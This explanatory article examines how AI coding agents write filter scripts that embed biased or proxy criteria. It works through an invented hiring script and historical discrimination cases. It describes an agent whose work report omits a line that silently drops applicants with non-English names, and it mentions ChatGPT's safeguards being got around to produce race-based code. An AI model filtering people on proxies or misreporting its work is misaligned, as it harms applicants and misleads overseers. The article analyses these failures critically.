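# Biased selection criteria in filtering code written by AI agents

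## What a generated filter is and how a criterion gets into it

A generated filter, or filter script, is a program that an AI agent writes to keep some applicants, records or items and discard the rest. An agent is a language model that can write files and run commands and programs to carry out a task. An employer might give it job applications, a benefits office might give it case records, and a website might give it comments. The user describes what they want in a sentence or two, and the agent turns that description into rules that a computer can apply to every row. A criterion is any rule, weight or processing step that changes who or what stays in.

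A criterion is biased if it depends on a sensitive attribute or a proxy for one. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, that should not decide the outcome. A proxy is a field that is not itself sensitive but carries information about a sensitive attribute, as year of graduation does about age. Software screening, and complaints that it rejects the wrong people, long predate AI agents. But in an ordinary recruitment system somebody had to choose the rule and switch it on, whereas the model can choose the rule in a generated filter, and the person who requested it may never open the script.

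### From request to shortlist

A language model on its own only produces text. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes how a surrounding program, the harness, lets it act. The model writes, in a fixed format, the name of a tool (such as one that runs shell commands) and the details of the action. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The model then writes its next step, and this repeats until the task is finished. If the tools include reading files, writing files and executing programs, the model and harness together form a coding agent.

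If a personnel officer asks an AI agent to "shortlist the strongest applicants" in a spreadsheet, the agent will typically look at the column names and a few rows, write a script, run it, and fix any errors. It then writes a work report, a plain-language account of what it did. Gunsilius and colleagues describe a similar process in economics, where a researcher puts data in a folder and states a question, and the agent inspects the data, writes code, tries some analyses, revises them, and reports one estimate.

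Cost is a large part of why a model would write a program to filter applications instead of reading them itself. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a guide to connecting agents to outside systems through an open standard, gives the example of a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows. If the agent filters the rows in code, five enter its context instead of all 10,000, which saves time and money. Intermediate results stay in the computing environment unless the code prints them. This improves efficiency and privacy, as Anthropic says, but it also means that neither a person nor the model may ever see the rejected rows. The guide also recommends that agents save working code as functions for later use, so a threshold that an agent made up for one vacancy could well be reused for the next.

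### The clerk's job

The following example is invented, numbers and all. A company advertises a clerk's job and 1,000 people apply. The personnel officer gives an agent the file `applicants.csv` with the request above. The agent writes these 15 lines of Python, a common programming language (the line numbers are only for reference):

```
 1  import csv, re
 2  with open("applicants.csv", encoding="utf-8") as f:
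 3      rows = list(csv.DictReader(f))
 4  rows = [r for r in rows if re.fullmatch("[A-Za-z ]+", r["name"])]  # drop malformed
 5  shortlist = []
 6  for r in rows:
 7      qualified = int(r["grad_year"]) >= 2012
 8      recent_experience = int(r["longest_gap_months"]) <= 6
 9      available = float(r["distance_km"]) <= 15
10      if qualified and recent_experience and available:
11          shortlist.append(r)
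12  with open("shortlist.csv", "w", encoding="utf-8", newline="") as f:
13      out = csv.DictWriter(f, fieldnames=rows[0].keys())
14      out.writeheader()
15      out.writerows(shortlist)
```

The script keeps 120 applicants, a selection rate of 12%. In its work report, the agent writes only that it "filtered on qualifications, recent experience and availability".

Lines 1 to 3 load the file, one row per applicant. Line 4 keeps a row only if the name contains nothing but spaces and the letters A to Z, in upper or lower case. The comment at the end of the line labels everything else malformed. The filter removes O'Neill, Muñoz, Zoë and Anne-Marie, along with anyone who typed a name in Chinese or Arabic script, even though there is nothing wrong with their records. Line 4 also stores the shortened list under the old name, `rows`, so the program no longer holds the original thousand rows,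 and it doesn't count how many it removed.

Line 7 requires graduation in 2012 or later. Someone who graduated at 22 in that year is about 36 in 2026, so most applicants much older than that fail, however good their qualifications. Someone who graduated at 45 in 2015 passes, so the line is an imperfect proxy for age. The variable is named `qualified`, but the comparison has little to do with qualifications, because an employer can't learn the subject or grade of a degree from its date.

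Line 8 rejects anyone with an employment gap of more than six months. The column holds the longest gap in the applicant's history, however long ago it was. A clerk who worked in the trade without a break for ten years until last week fails `recent_experience` if she took nine months off before that to have a child. Line 9 requires a home within 15 km. Distance may affect availability, but the script has no information about trains, cars or willingness to move. Distance also depends on where applicants can afford to live.

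The `and` in line 10 requires applicants to pass all three tests, so no strength elsewhere can make up for a seventh month out of work. The officer asked for the strongest applicants, but no line measures strength, so the script selects everyone who passes three eligibility tests and a spelling check. Lines 11 to 15 collect and save those applicants. The script doesn't list the other 880 or record which line removed them.

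Each phrase in the work report matches a variable name in lines 7 to 9. Line 4 has no counterpart in it.

### Four ways for a criterion to enter

The most visible way a criterion gets into a filter is as an explicit condition on a sensitive attribute. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows a function that GPT-4 wrote in late 2023, `assess_employability`, which rates candidates as highly employable because they are aged between 30 and 50. It also shows a ChatGPT function that judges whether someone is poor by age alone. Both models are long out of date, and these examples don't show how often current models write code like this. The clerk's script contains no such condition.

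A score weight works more quietly. Instead of rejecting people outright, a script can give each applicant points and keep the top 120:

```
score = 3 * typing_test - 0.5 * gap_months
```

Here a year out of work lowers an applicant's score by six points, as much as losing two points on the typing test. No one is rejected automatically for a gap, but a gap lowers an applicant's rank, and whether they fall below the cut-off depends on how close together the scores are there. A reader who sees the 0.5 can't tell from that line alone how many cases it decides.

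Instead of setting the weights itself, the agent can write a script that trains a statistical model on past decisions. The agent then picks the columns, and the training sets the weights. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) calls bias that enters through this choice of columns "covert", and bias from a written condition on an attribute such as race "overt". When the bias is covert, no line in the program states how race affects an applicant's chances.

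Lines 7, 8 and 9 of the clerk's script are proxy thresholds. Each is a cut-off on an ordinary-looking field that separates people partly by age, by whether they have had children or been ill, or by income. How strongly a field stands in for one of these attributes depends on the data, so it can't be determined from the script alone.

Line 4 drops records during data cleaning. Unlike the rest, it doesn't look like a decision about anyone. It comes before the selection, under a comment about malformed rows, and a reader looking for the hiring rule will probably start at line 7.

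The most common version of this loss is listwise deletion, the removal of every row with a missing value. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) points out that analysts often assume values are missing at random, when the gaps tend to follow people's economic or demographic position. *FairPrep* (2019) reports that in the Adult Income data, a standard test set, native country is four times more likely to be missing for non-white people than for white people. Deleting the incomplete rows therefore raises the share of white people in the data, even though the deletion rule doesn't mention race. *Fair Preprocessing* (2021) found that, in complete programs, removing rows with missing values introduced bias, and filling the gaps with averages or typical values did better.

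Even a careful analyst can miss how much a cleaning rule affects the sample. Gunsilius and colleagues had agents analyse a well-known survey of 410 fast-food restaurants, taken before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. Keeping every restaurant with complete staff counts, and entering permanently closed ones as having no staff, leaves 391. Keeping only those that answered the second survey leaves 385. The second rule drops the six restaurants that had closed permanently, which matter a good deal to a study of lost jobs.

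### Where the choices come from

Nobody asked for a 2012 cut-off. With a single script, a reader can usually only guess where the cut-off came from, because the code doesn't include the reason for it. Some origins are likely, though, and more than one can contribute to the same line.

One way a criterion gets in is through the request itself. "Strongest" could mean fastest typist, longest service or best references, so the filter needs a more specific criterion. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write up the answer, sorts 1,922 responses to underspecified requests into three kinds of behaviour: asking the user, going ahead on openly stated assumptions, and going ahead unaware. The clerk's agent fits the third kind, because it didn't ask the officer what "strongest" meant and its report doesn't indicate that the word was open to interpretation.

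More precise requests also leave many choices open. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports nearly 5,000 agent runs on three datasets. The hypothesis and the quantity to estimate were fixed, but the agents decided how to clean the data, how to treat missing data and which variables to use. After a second AI system screened out the unsound analyses, some of the remaining ones still reached opposite conclusions, and in a dataset on television news and political opinion the estimates ranged from negative to positive. The size of that spread doesn't carry over to the officer's request, because the models in the study were set to vary their output and the agents were testing hypotheses, not choosing people. But the officer's request specified far less than the study's instructions did. Since a model chooses its words partly at random, a second run on the same file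 might put the cut-off at 2010, or leave it out.

Another likely origin is what the model learned in training. Fuller, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Workers*, surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany and found that 48% of employers filtered applicants for middle-skill jobs on employment gaps of more than six months, believing that people with more recent experience have better skills. The filters excluded, among others, people who had left work because of a difficult pregnancy, their own or a relative's illness, or a military spouse's new posting, and recruiters never saw their applications. A model trained on a lot of writing about recruitment may well reproduce this practice. This is conjecture, but line 8 uses the same threshold.

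An agent can only filter on what is in the file, and it will favour columns that are easy to compare. `distance_km` is a number, so it takes a single comparison, while a cover letter would need reading. The experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Bui and colleagues both gave the model a list of attributes, some of them sensitive, and allowed it to use any of them. Bui and colleagues also included irrelevant columns such as favourite colour and favourite prime number. Llama 3.3 70B used 11.0% of these and 89.1% of the sensitive attributes. Bui and colleagues conclude that the model deliberately chooses to include the sensitive ones. The figures support a slightly weaker claim, that the model picks columns that look useful for prediction and treats race or age as useful. It is hard to tell from the output whether the model ever recognises that these columns need care.

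Convenience explains much of the rest, especially in cleaning. The pattern in line 4 is short, runs without errors, and would do no harm on a file of English names without hyphens or apostrophes. Missing values are another case, because if one applicant had left `grad_year` blank, line 7 would stop the program with an error, and the quickest fix is to skip every row with a blank in it. *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (2025), a survey of such systems, reports that when important values are missing, agents normally fill the gaps or remove the incomplete rows, following preset rules and their own knowledge of the field. A programmer in a hurry does the same, but at least knows that some rows have been removed.

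### Direct discrimination and unequal effect

The law and most of the research distinguish two ways a filter can discriminate. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a sensitive attribute. A line of code that rejects everyone over 50 is a clear example. Under Huang and colleagues' test, a function is biased for an attribute if changing only that attribute changes the output.

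The clerk's script passes this test for age, sex and race because it reads none of them. If an applicant's age changes but her graduation year doesn't, lines 7 to 10 give the same answer.

The other wrong is unequal effect, also called disparate impact or, in European law, indirect discrimination. It occurs when a rule that applies to everybody disadvantages one group much more than others. If a larger share of the women than of the men in the file have taken a long break to look after children, line 8 will remove a larger share of the women, even though it doesn't mention sex and nobody intended that result. Whether an unequal effect is unlawful depends largely on whether the employer can show that the job needs the rule. A limit of 15 km might be defensible for a caretaker who has to reach the building quickly at night, but it is hard to defend for a clerk who works office hours.

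The line between direct and indirect discrimination is less clear than the definitions suggest. An employer who picks graduation year to keep out older people is discriminating directly, because the purpose counts as well as the wording. This is hard to apply to code written by an agent, since the officer never thought about graduation years and it is unclear what it would mean for the model to have had a purpose. If a manager who wanted a young office had written the same 15 lines, that would be a different and worse act.

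### Benefit records and online comments

This structure is not specific to hiring. The Dutch Education Executive Agency, DUO, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and for years it used an algorithm to choose whom to check for abuse. People, not an AI agent, wrote the rules. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, a student's risk score went up for taking a vocational course, for being younger and for living close to the parental home. These criteria are score weights, and one of them uses age explicitly. The Dutch data protection authority found that the factors rested on "experience and common sense" and lacked an objective justification.

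Distance from the parents' home also did harm as a proxy for migration background. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* reports that students with a migration background tended to live closer to their parents, so the algorithm selected them for more checks although it held no data on migration. The education minister apologised for "indirect discrimination". Living close counted against the Dutch students, whereas living far away counts against the applicants for the clerk's job, so the same field can hurt people in either direction, depending on the geography and the rule. An agent given DUO's files and told to pick out the cases most worth a visit would have had the same columns, and quite possibly would have made the same common-sense assumption about them.

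In another invented example, a news site asks an agent to clear out low-quality comments. The agent writes a script that deletes any comment in which more than a tenth of the characters fall outside the basic English set, and reports that it has removed spam. The script deletes most comments in Arabic, Hindi or Russian. It applies the same test as line 4 of the clerk's script, but to sentences instead of names. It can therefore exclude these commenters even if the file has no fields about them.

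An agent can also write a filter that nobody asked for. *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models write and run code during a web search to filter the results before they reach the model's context, with the aim of improving accuracy and lowering cost. The user has only asked a question and may not know that the results were filtered.

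## The view that written rules are easier to check than a model's judgement

Anyone who knows a little Python can find the faults in the clerk's script, because every rule it applies is in its 15 lines. If the agent had instead judged the 1,000 applications one at a time, it might have favoured recent graduates just as strongly, but no code would show the bias as line 7 of the script does. On this view, an organisation that uses AI to sort people should prefer a written rule to case-by-case judgement, because people can read the rule and prove any bias in it.

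### Why a script is easier to question

A script applies the same rules to every applicant, and an auditor who reruns the clerk's script on the same file next month will get the same 120 names. A personnel officer may be stricter late on a Friday, and a language model can give two different verdicts on the same application.

The auditor can also run the script on made-up applicants. In a counterfactual test, she copies a rejected application, changes the graduation year from 2011 to 2012 and runs the script again. Any change in the result comes from that edit. She can test a model this way too, but she has to run each version many times to separate the effect of the edit from chance, and she still can't be sure what the model will do with the next application. The test hardly works on a person, because they will remember the first version.

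Asking for reasons doesn't reliably show how a person or a model reached a decision. An officer who turns down a man of 58 may sincerely say that the man seemed overqualified, when the real reason was his age. A model's explanation is more generated text, and it may not match whatever produced the verdict. But the comparison in line 7 is the rule that the computer carries out. If an applicant passes lines 4, 8 and 9 and fails line 7, she isn't on the shortlist because of her graduation year.

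Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) make the legal version of this argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They write that the legal system often can't tell whether anyone has discriminated, because human decisions are so ambiguous. They argue that algorithms can create new opportunities to detect discrimination, and that they expose the trade-offs between competing values. Their later paper, *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020), accepts that algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination as organisations now use them, but adds that they require far more specificity than is usually possible with human decisions.

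The 2018 paper's argument depends on the appropriate requirements being in place, and it predates agents that write and run their own filters. The clerk's script is so short that it suits the argument better than most algorithms do in that respect. It suits the argument less well in another, because part of the appeal of specificity is that somebody has to decide what "strongest" means before a computer can apply it. The script is specific, but nobody at the company made that decision.

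### St George's Hospital Medical School

The best-known case in favour of this view comes from St George's, a London medical school, in the 1980s. The school received about 2,000 applications a year for 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and offered places to about 70% of those interviewed, so most of the selection happened at the first sift. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an admissions assessor, wrote a program to take over that sift. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and hoped to make the assessors' decisions more consistent.

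*A blot on the profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), reports that by 1979 the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum reports that the program agreed with the panel 90 to 95 percent of the time, which is a different measure. Two sets of scores can correlate closely and still put a fair number of borderline applicants on opposite sides of a cut-off. The school was satisfied with the match, and by 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

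The national application form didn't ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth and classed each applicant as Caucasian or non-Caucasian. The program then used race and sex to calculate the score. According to IEEE Spectrum, the penalty was 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman. Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 applicants a year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or race. Sixty is only 3% of the applicants, but it equals about an eighth of the number of interviews the school held.

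Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, came across the program by chance in November 1986. In a blog post written more than thirty years later, he says he passed an open door and saw an administrator, William Evans, entering an application. At Collier's request, Evans set the applicant to male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19, which meant an interview. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37, which meant rejection. Low scores are better in Collier's account, whereas IEEE Spectrum describes points being deducted, but the difference of 18 equals the sum of the two deductions. Because sex and race were changed together, the scores couldn't show how much each one counted. Evans, who knew the program, told Collier that race counted for much more than sex.

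Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination and published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later a minister told the UK Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven. The Commission chose not to serve a formal notice on the school, and the school offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

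The published accounts don't settle whether Franglen set the program's weights by hand or by a statistical fit. Lowry and Macpherson describe a program that he wrote after analysing the staff's choices and then modified until it matched them, which sounds like adjustment by hand. According to IEEE Spectrum, Franglen said that the rules came from data on earlier admissions. The *Incident 43* entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from automated systems, also lists past admission decisions among the program's data. These descriptions are compatible, since a person can study old decisions and then set a weight by hand. The difference matters little to the argument, because either way the program gave a non-European name a definite penalty that an investigator could establish. A large trained model might have had the same bias without any single number that revealed it.

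St George's had a better record on race than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Collier and Burke had already published an article accusing several of the other schools of discrimination. But Lowry and Macpherson point out that little can be concluded from such percentages without knowing the proportion among applicants, which nobody could obtain at the time. So Westminster remained under suspicion, while the Commission could prove its case against St George's. The St George's program reproduced bias that the school's assessors already had, and IEEE Spectrum concludes that the school got caught only because it had put that bias into a program. This strongly supports the view that written rules are easier to check, though it is a single case.

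### iTutorGroup

The alleged rule in the iTutorGroup case was even simpler. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2023), the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law, alleged that the company's application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, including more than 200 qualified applicants. Such a rule would fit on one line of Python, and both age and sex would be visible in it.

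The agency's complaint described an applicant who gave her real birth date and was immediately rejected. HR Dive reports that she applied again about a day later with identical details except for a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview. Her two applications are good evidence that date of birth mattered, but they can't show that the limit for women was 55 or that men had a different one. To find that out, an investigator would need many more trial applications or the program itself.

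The company settled for $365,000. It denied the allegations and said its tutors were independent contractors, not employees under the age discrimination act. Because the case settled, the agency's claim about the exact cut-offs was never tested at trial. The settlement also bars the company from asking for applicants' birth dates. That would stop the alleged rule but not line 7 of the clerk's script, which needs only a graduation year.

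### Who looked, and when

In both cases an investigator could describe the rule exactly, including the points or age it used, but neither organisation corrected its rule unprompted. The St George's program did the school's initial selection for four years before an insider reported it, and the iTutorGroup case depended on a rejected applicant who became suspicious and applied a second time.

Many staff at St George's didn't know what the program contained, and Lowry and Macpherson add that those who did know failed to report the bias. Collier reports that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. He also reports that when Evans raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. When Collier asked the dean how the school selected students, the dean told him he wouldn't understand the program. When Collier confronted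 Franglen, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse".

According to IEEE Spectrum, an internal review had also noticed the rules on name and place of birth, and Franglen assured the reviewers that these would have only a marginal effect. The reviewers could see the rules, but to find out how many applicants missed interviews because of them, somebody had to run the program on a year's applicants without the penalties and count how many more would have got an interview. The school could have done this at any time after 1979.

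The Commission's recommendations addressed the organisation more than the code. It said that everyone who takes part in selection is responsible for finding out what the program contains, and that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage. The argument by Kleinberg and colleagues depends on requirements like these. The clerk's script meets neither, because one officer handles the whole task and may never open the file. Others may not have time to open it either, because an agent can write a filter, run it and delete it within a minute, whereas Franglen's program stayed in use for years and had an operator who knew how it behaved.

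The evidence also has a selection problem. People know about these two rules because someone exposed them. The cases show that a written rule is easier to prove once somebody investigates, but they can't show how many written rules nobody has questioned.

### Why access to the code may not be enough

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Most people can't read code, and even experts often struggle to predict a program's behaviour by reading it. If the program learns its rule from data, the code shows how the program learns but not the rule it learned. This applies to filters that train a model on past hiring decisions.

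It applies less to 15 lines of plain Python, though even a short script needs a reader who knows what to look for. An officer called Smith could read line 4 and not notice that it removes O'Neill. Publishing code doesn't guarantee that such a reader will see it. The Heartbleed flaw entered OpenSSL, security code used by hundreds of thousands of web servers, in 2011. The code was public and, as Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* notes, everyone agreed on what the right outcome should be, but nobody identified the flaw until 2014. The clerk's script is far shorter than OpenSSL, but people who read line 9 may not even agree that a 15 km limit is a fault.

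Kroll and colleagues raise another objection, more serious for agents, that people can still wonder whether a published rule was the one that decided their case. An agent often writes several versions of a script while it fixes errors, and the one left in the folder may not be the one that produced the shortlist. If the company still has the original file, the officer can run the script again and see whether the same 120 names come out. That check fails if the script breaks ties at random or depends on something that has since changed. In an article for the LSE, Kroll gives a similar example of a draw whose winner nobody could confirm, even with all the code, because a later reviewer can't recreate the system's original state.

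Kroll still argues, in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. He and his co-authors want organisations to build in the means of checking from the start. For example, an organisation could publish a digital fingerprint of its rule before using the rule. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the rule, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the rule later. With such tools, an organisation can prove that it applied an announced set of rules consistently in every case, a property Kroll and his co-authors call procedural regularity. They acknowledge that rules applied consistently may still be bad.

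Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools can't prevent discriminatory outcomes on their own, because the causes often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. For example, the company could prove that it applied the six-month limit in line 8 of the clerk's script to every applicant who reached that line, and the limit could still affect women unequally.

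## The view that generated code hides the criterion

On the contrary view, turning a rule into code takes it out of the sentences that people read. Anyone could read the graduation cut-off in line 7 of the clerk's 15-line script, but the personnel officer has a shortlist and a one-sentence work report, and no reason to open the file. If the agent had written "I rejected everyone who left university before 2012", the officer would probably have objected. The view rests on four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true: training a model to avoid prejudice works less well on code than on prose, users don't read the scripts, rejected records leave no text behind, and a single rule repeats its error on every applicant.

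### Training that may miss code

In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Steven Piantadosi, a computational cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked it for a Python function to judge from race and gender whether someone would be a good scientist. According to the news site The Story Exchange, the code it returned accepted only white men. ChatGPT had safeguards against discriminatory content, but Piantadosi got around them by making his request in an unusual format. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advised him to give the answer a "thumbs down", the button that sends feedback to the company's engineers.

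One explanation is that developers teach a chatbot to avoid prejudice mostly by correcting its answers in ordinary language. It may then learn to refuse to give an opinion about race without learning to refuse to write a function that expresses the same opinion. But The Story Exchange quotes song lyrics from ChatGPT in which a woman in a lab coat is probably there to clean the floor, so the safeguards may have been weak against any unusual format, not only code. Piantadosi also told the model to use race and gender, whereas the personnel officer mentioned no criterion.

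Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*, using three families of code-completion models (Codex, InCoder and CodeGen). Each prompt contained two finished functions on harmless subjects, one that picks out bad cars and one that picks out delicious apples. The prompt ended with the opening line of a third function, such as `find_disgusting_people(people, ethnicity)`, for the model to complete. InCoder completed that one by selecting everyone whose ethnicity was "Hispanic". The test combined 49 adjectives with eight characteristics, including religion, age and occupation, to make 392 prompts, and each model completed each prompt ten times.

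The main measure is the Code Bias Score, the share of generated programs that a trained classifier marks as biased. Codex, the largest model, scored 82.64%, and the smaller ones scored between 9.36% and 62.65%. Within each family, the larger models scored higher.

A program counted as biased if it named any real group, whatever the adjective, so these figures need careful interpretation. A function that finds "stylish" people by selecting white people counts the same as one that finds "disgusting" people by selecting Muslims. Codex scored 82.38% on randomly chosen positive adjectives and 81.90% on negative ones. The template also makes the model more likely to name a group, because both example functions compare a characteristic with a fixed value, such as "red" for the apples. When Liu and colleagues removed the two examples, the scores of the InCoder and CodeGen models they checked fell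 to zero. They think the models need examples to reason well enough to complete the task. But a model that follows the pattern in the examples also has to put some group after the equals sign.

The study can't show that safety training misses code, either, because its models were built to continue programs and had not been trained as polite assistants. A direct test would ask one model for the same judgment in prose and as a function, and compare how often it declines each request. Neither Piantadosi nor Liu and colleagues did this, and their results leave open how a model from 2026 would answer such requests. Bui and colleagues tested a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, though it is no longer recent. It used most of the sensitive attributes that the researchers offered it, so the problem hadn't disappeared with the models of 2022.

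The claim is more plausible for proxies than for insults. Even a model that always refused to write a condition on race might write line 7, because `int(r["grad_year"]) >= 2012` looks nothing like a prejudiced sentence. If the same model had to tell a rejected applicant that she graduated too long ago, it might well recognise the problem. This is a guess about how models generalise, and it needs the same paired test.

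### Scripts that nobody opens

To catch bad code, software companies have programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this process changed at a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took up much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

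The company kept about the same share of changes as before, and the share that developers later reversed didn't rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss many defects. These measures would almost certainly miss a biased criterion, because developers reverse a change when something stops working, and the clerk's script works with line 7 in it.

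In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep pace with the code. Only 56% said they inspected the list of changed lines, and only 20% said they logged or audited what the agent did.

All of this concerns code that somebody means to keep. A one-off data script usually gets less attention because it never becomes part of a product. It needs no pull request, so no colleague has to approve it, and the agent can run it immediately. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on prototypes. A personnel officer who wants a shortlist quickly has even less reason to treat a 15-line script as software.

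The closest evidence on how people check such scripts comes from scientists. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts collected in 2025. In each, a researcher described one task they had used AI for, often handling or analysing data. Just over half described running the code to see whether it was acceptable. Fewer mentioned reading it, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. The study counted only the checks that people wrote down, so the real figures may be higher. But running the clerk's script is a poor check, because it finishes without an error and produces 120 plausible applicants. Unlike these researchers, many people who ask an agent for a shortlist can't program.

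An agent may still show the user the script when it asks permission to run it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each tester's session. Only 13.6% of them stopped it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, a tester who approves a clearly dangerous command is unlikely to reject a script because it filters by graduation year.

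The automated check doesn't fill this gap. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but it screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The clerk's script reads one spreadsheet and writes another, so nothing in it should trigger the check.

Many users had already stopped approving each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they still oversee the agent, but by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving every action. That may work for a long programming job, but the user has to know that something has gone wrong,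 and an agent could write and run the clerk's script within the median turn of about 45 seconds.

Reviewing an agent's code does seem to help people understand it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who reviewed an agent's changes file by file understood the resulting code better than people who accepted them automatically. But on average, even these reviewers understood the code less well than people who had used a chatbot. The participants chose how carefully to review, so the careful reviewers may have been better programmers to begin with.

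### Rejected applicants who leave no text

The clerk's script rejects 880 people without writing anything about any of them. A person who goes through applications one at a time often leaves notes on the rejections, even if each says only "gap too long", and a model that judges each case can also write a sentence about each one. Such notes may misstate the real reason, but someone who read 50 of them would notice that gaps kept coming up.

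In the spreadsheet example in Anthropic's guide to code execution, the model doesn't receive the orders that the script filters out. The script keeps the orders whose status is "pending", then prints how many it found and the first five for the model. Both outputs describe only the orders that the filter kept. If half the rows had the status "Pending" with a capital P, the script would drop those orders, and the model would receive a smaller count and five valid rows.

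An agent that checked the clerk's shortlist this way would see five applicants with recent degrees, short employment gaps and short commutes. They might all be good candidates. A reader can't tell who is missing from a sample of the people who got through, unless they already know what the full list looked like.

The guide also describes a privacy measure that could make this harder to notice. The harness can replace personal details with placeholders such as "NAME_1", which protects applicants by keeping their details out of the model's context. But a model that received only placeholders couldn't notice that every name on the shortlist consists of plain English letters, which is the only visible sign of what line 4 did.

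The problem is much smaller for someone who investigates later. The clerk's script doesn't change `applicants.csv`, so the officer can remove the 120 selected names from a copy of the file and see all 880 rejected applicants, with their gaps and graduation years. A few more lines of code would also have printed how many people each test removed. The loss is more serious when nobody keeps the original data, as when an agent filters search results in code and discards the rest. In hiring, the information usually still exists, but nothing prompts anyone to look at it.

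### One mistake applied to everyone

Suppose that ten people each read 100 of the applications. One of them distrusts gaps in employment and another barely notices them, so an applicant with a seven-month gap has a fair chance of reaching a sympathetic reader. If the readers' leanings are independent and centre on zero, they partly cancel out, and the typical net leaning across all 1,000 applications is about a third of one reader's, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of readers (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). The script applies the same rule to all 1,000 applications, so line 8 rejects everyone with a seven-month gap.

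This argument works only if the readers are biased in different directions. At St George's, the assessors' bias ran the same way as the program's, so adding more assessors who shared it wouldn't have cancelled it. A model that judges each application separately has the same problem, because any bias it has applies to every application. The argument therefore supports using a varied group of people instead of a script, but gives little reason to prefer a model's case-by-case judgement. Uniform errors are also easier to prove. If nobody with a gap of more than six months ever gets through, an investigator can find that pattern in the results much sooner than they could find ten readers' differing prejudices.

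### The Veterans Affairs contracts

A script that the US government used in 2025 made repeated errors of this kind, and outsiders found many of its faults by reading it. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote it for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. It was meant to identify contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Lavingia had no experience of government or health care and finished the first version on his second day, using AI to help write the code. The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable".

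Unlike the clerk's script, which applied fixed thresholds, it sent the text of each contract to a language model with written instructions, and the model decided whether the contract was munchable. Some of the criteria were in the code and others were in the English instructions, and a reader could examine both.

ProPublica showed the code to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all called it flawed. The script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The instructions told the model to keep contracts that directly supported patient care, but were vague about much of what that meant. The model flagged internet services for the department's offices as too far removed from patients. It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, after failing to extract any information about that contract.

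The model also valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Independent misreadings would have produced many different values, but these all produced the same one. The 10,000-character limit is a clearer example of a single choice with a wide effect, because one line of code truncated every contract longer than that.

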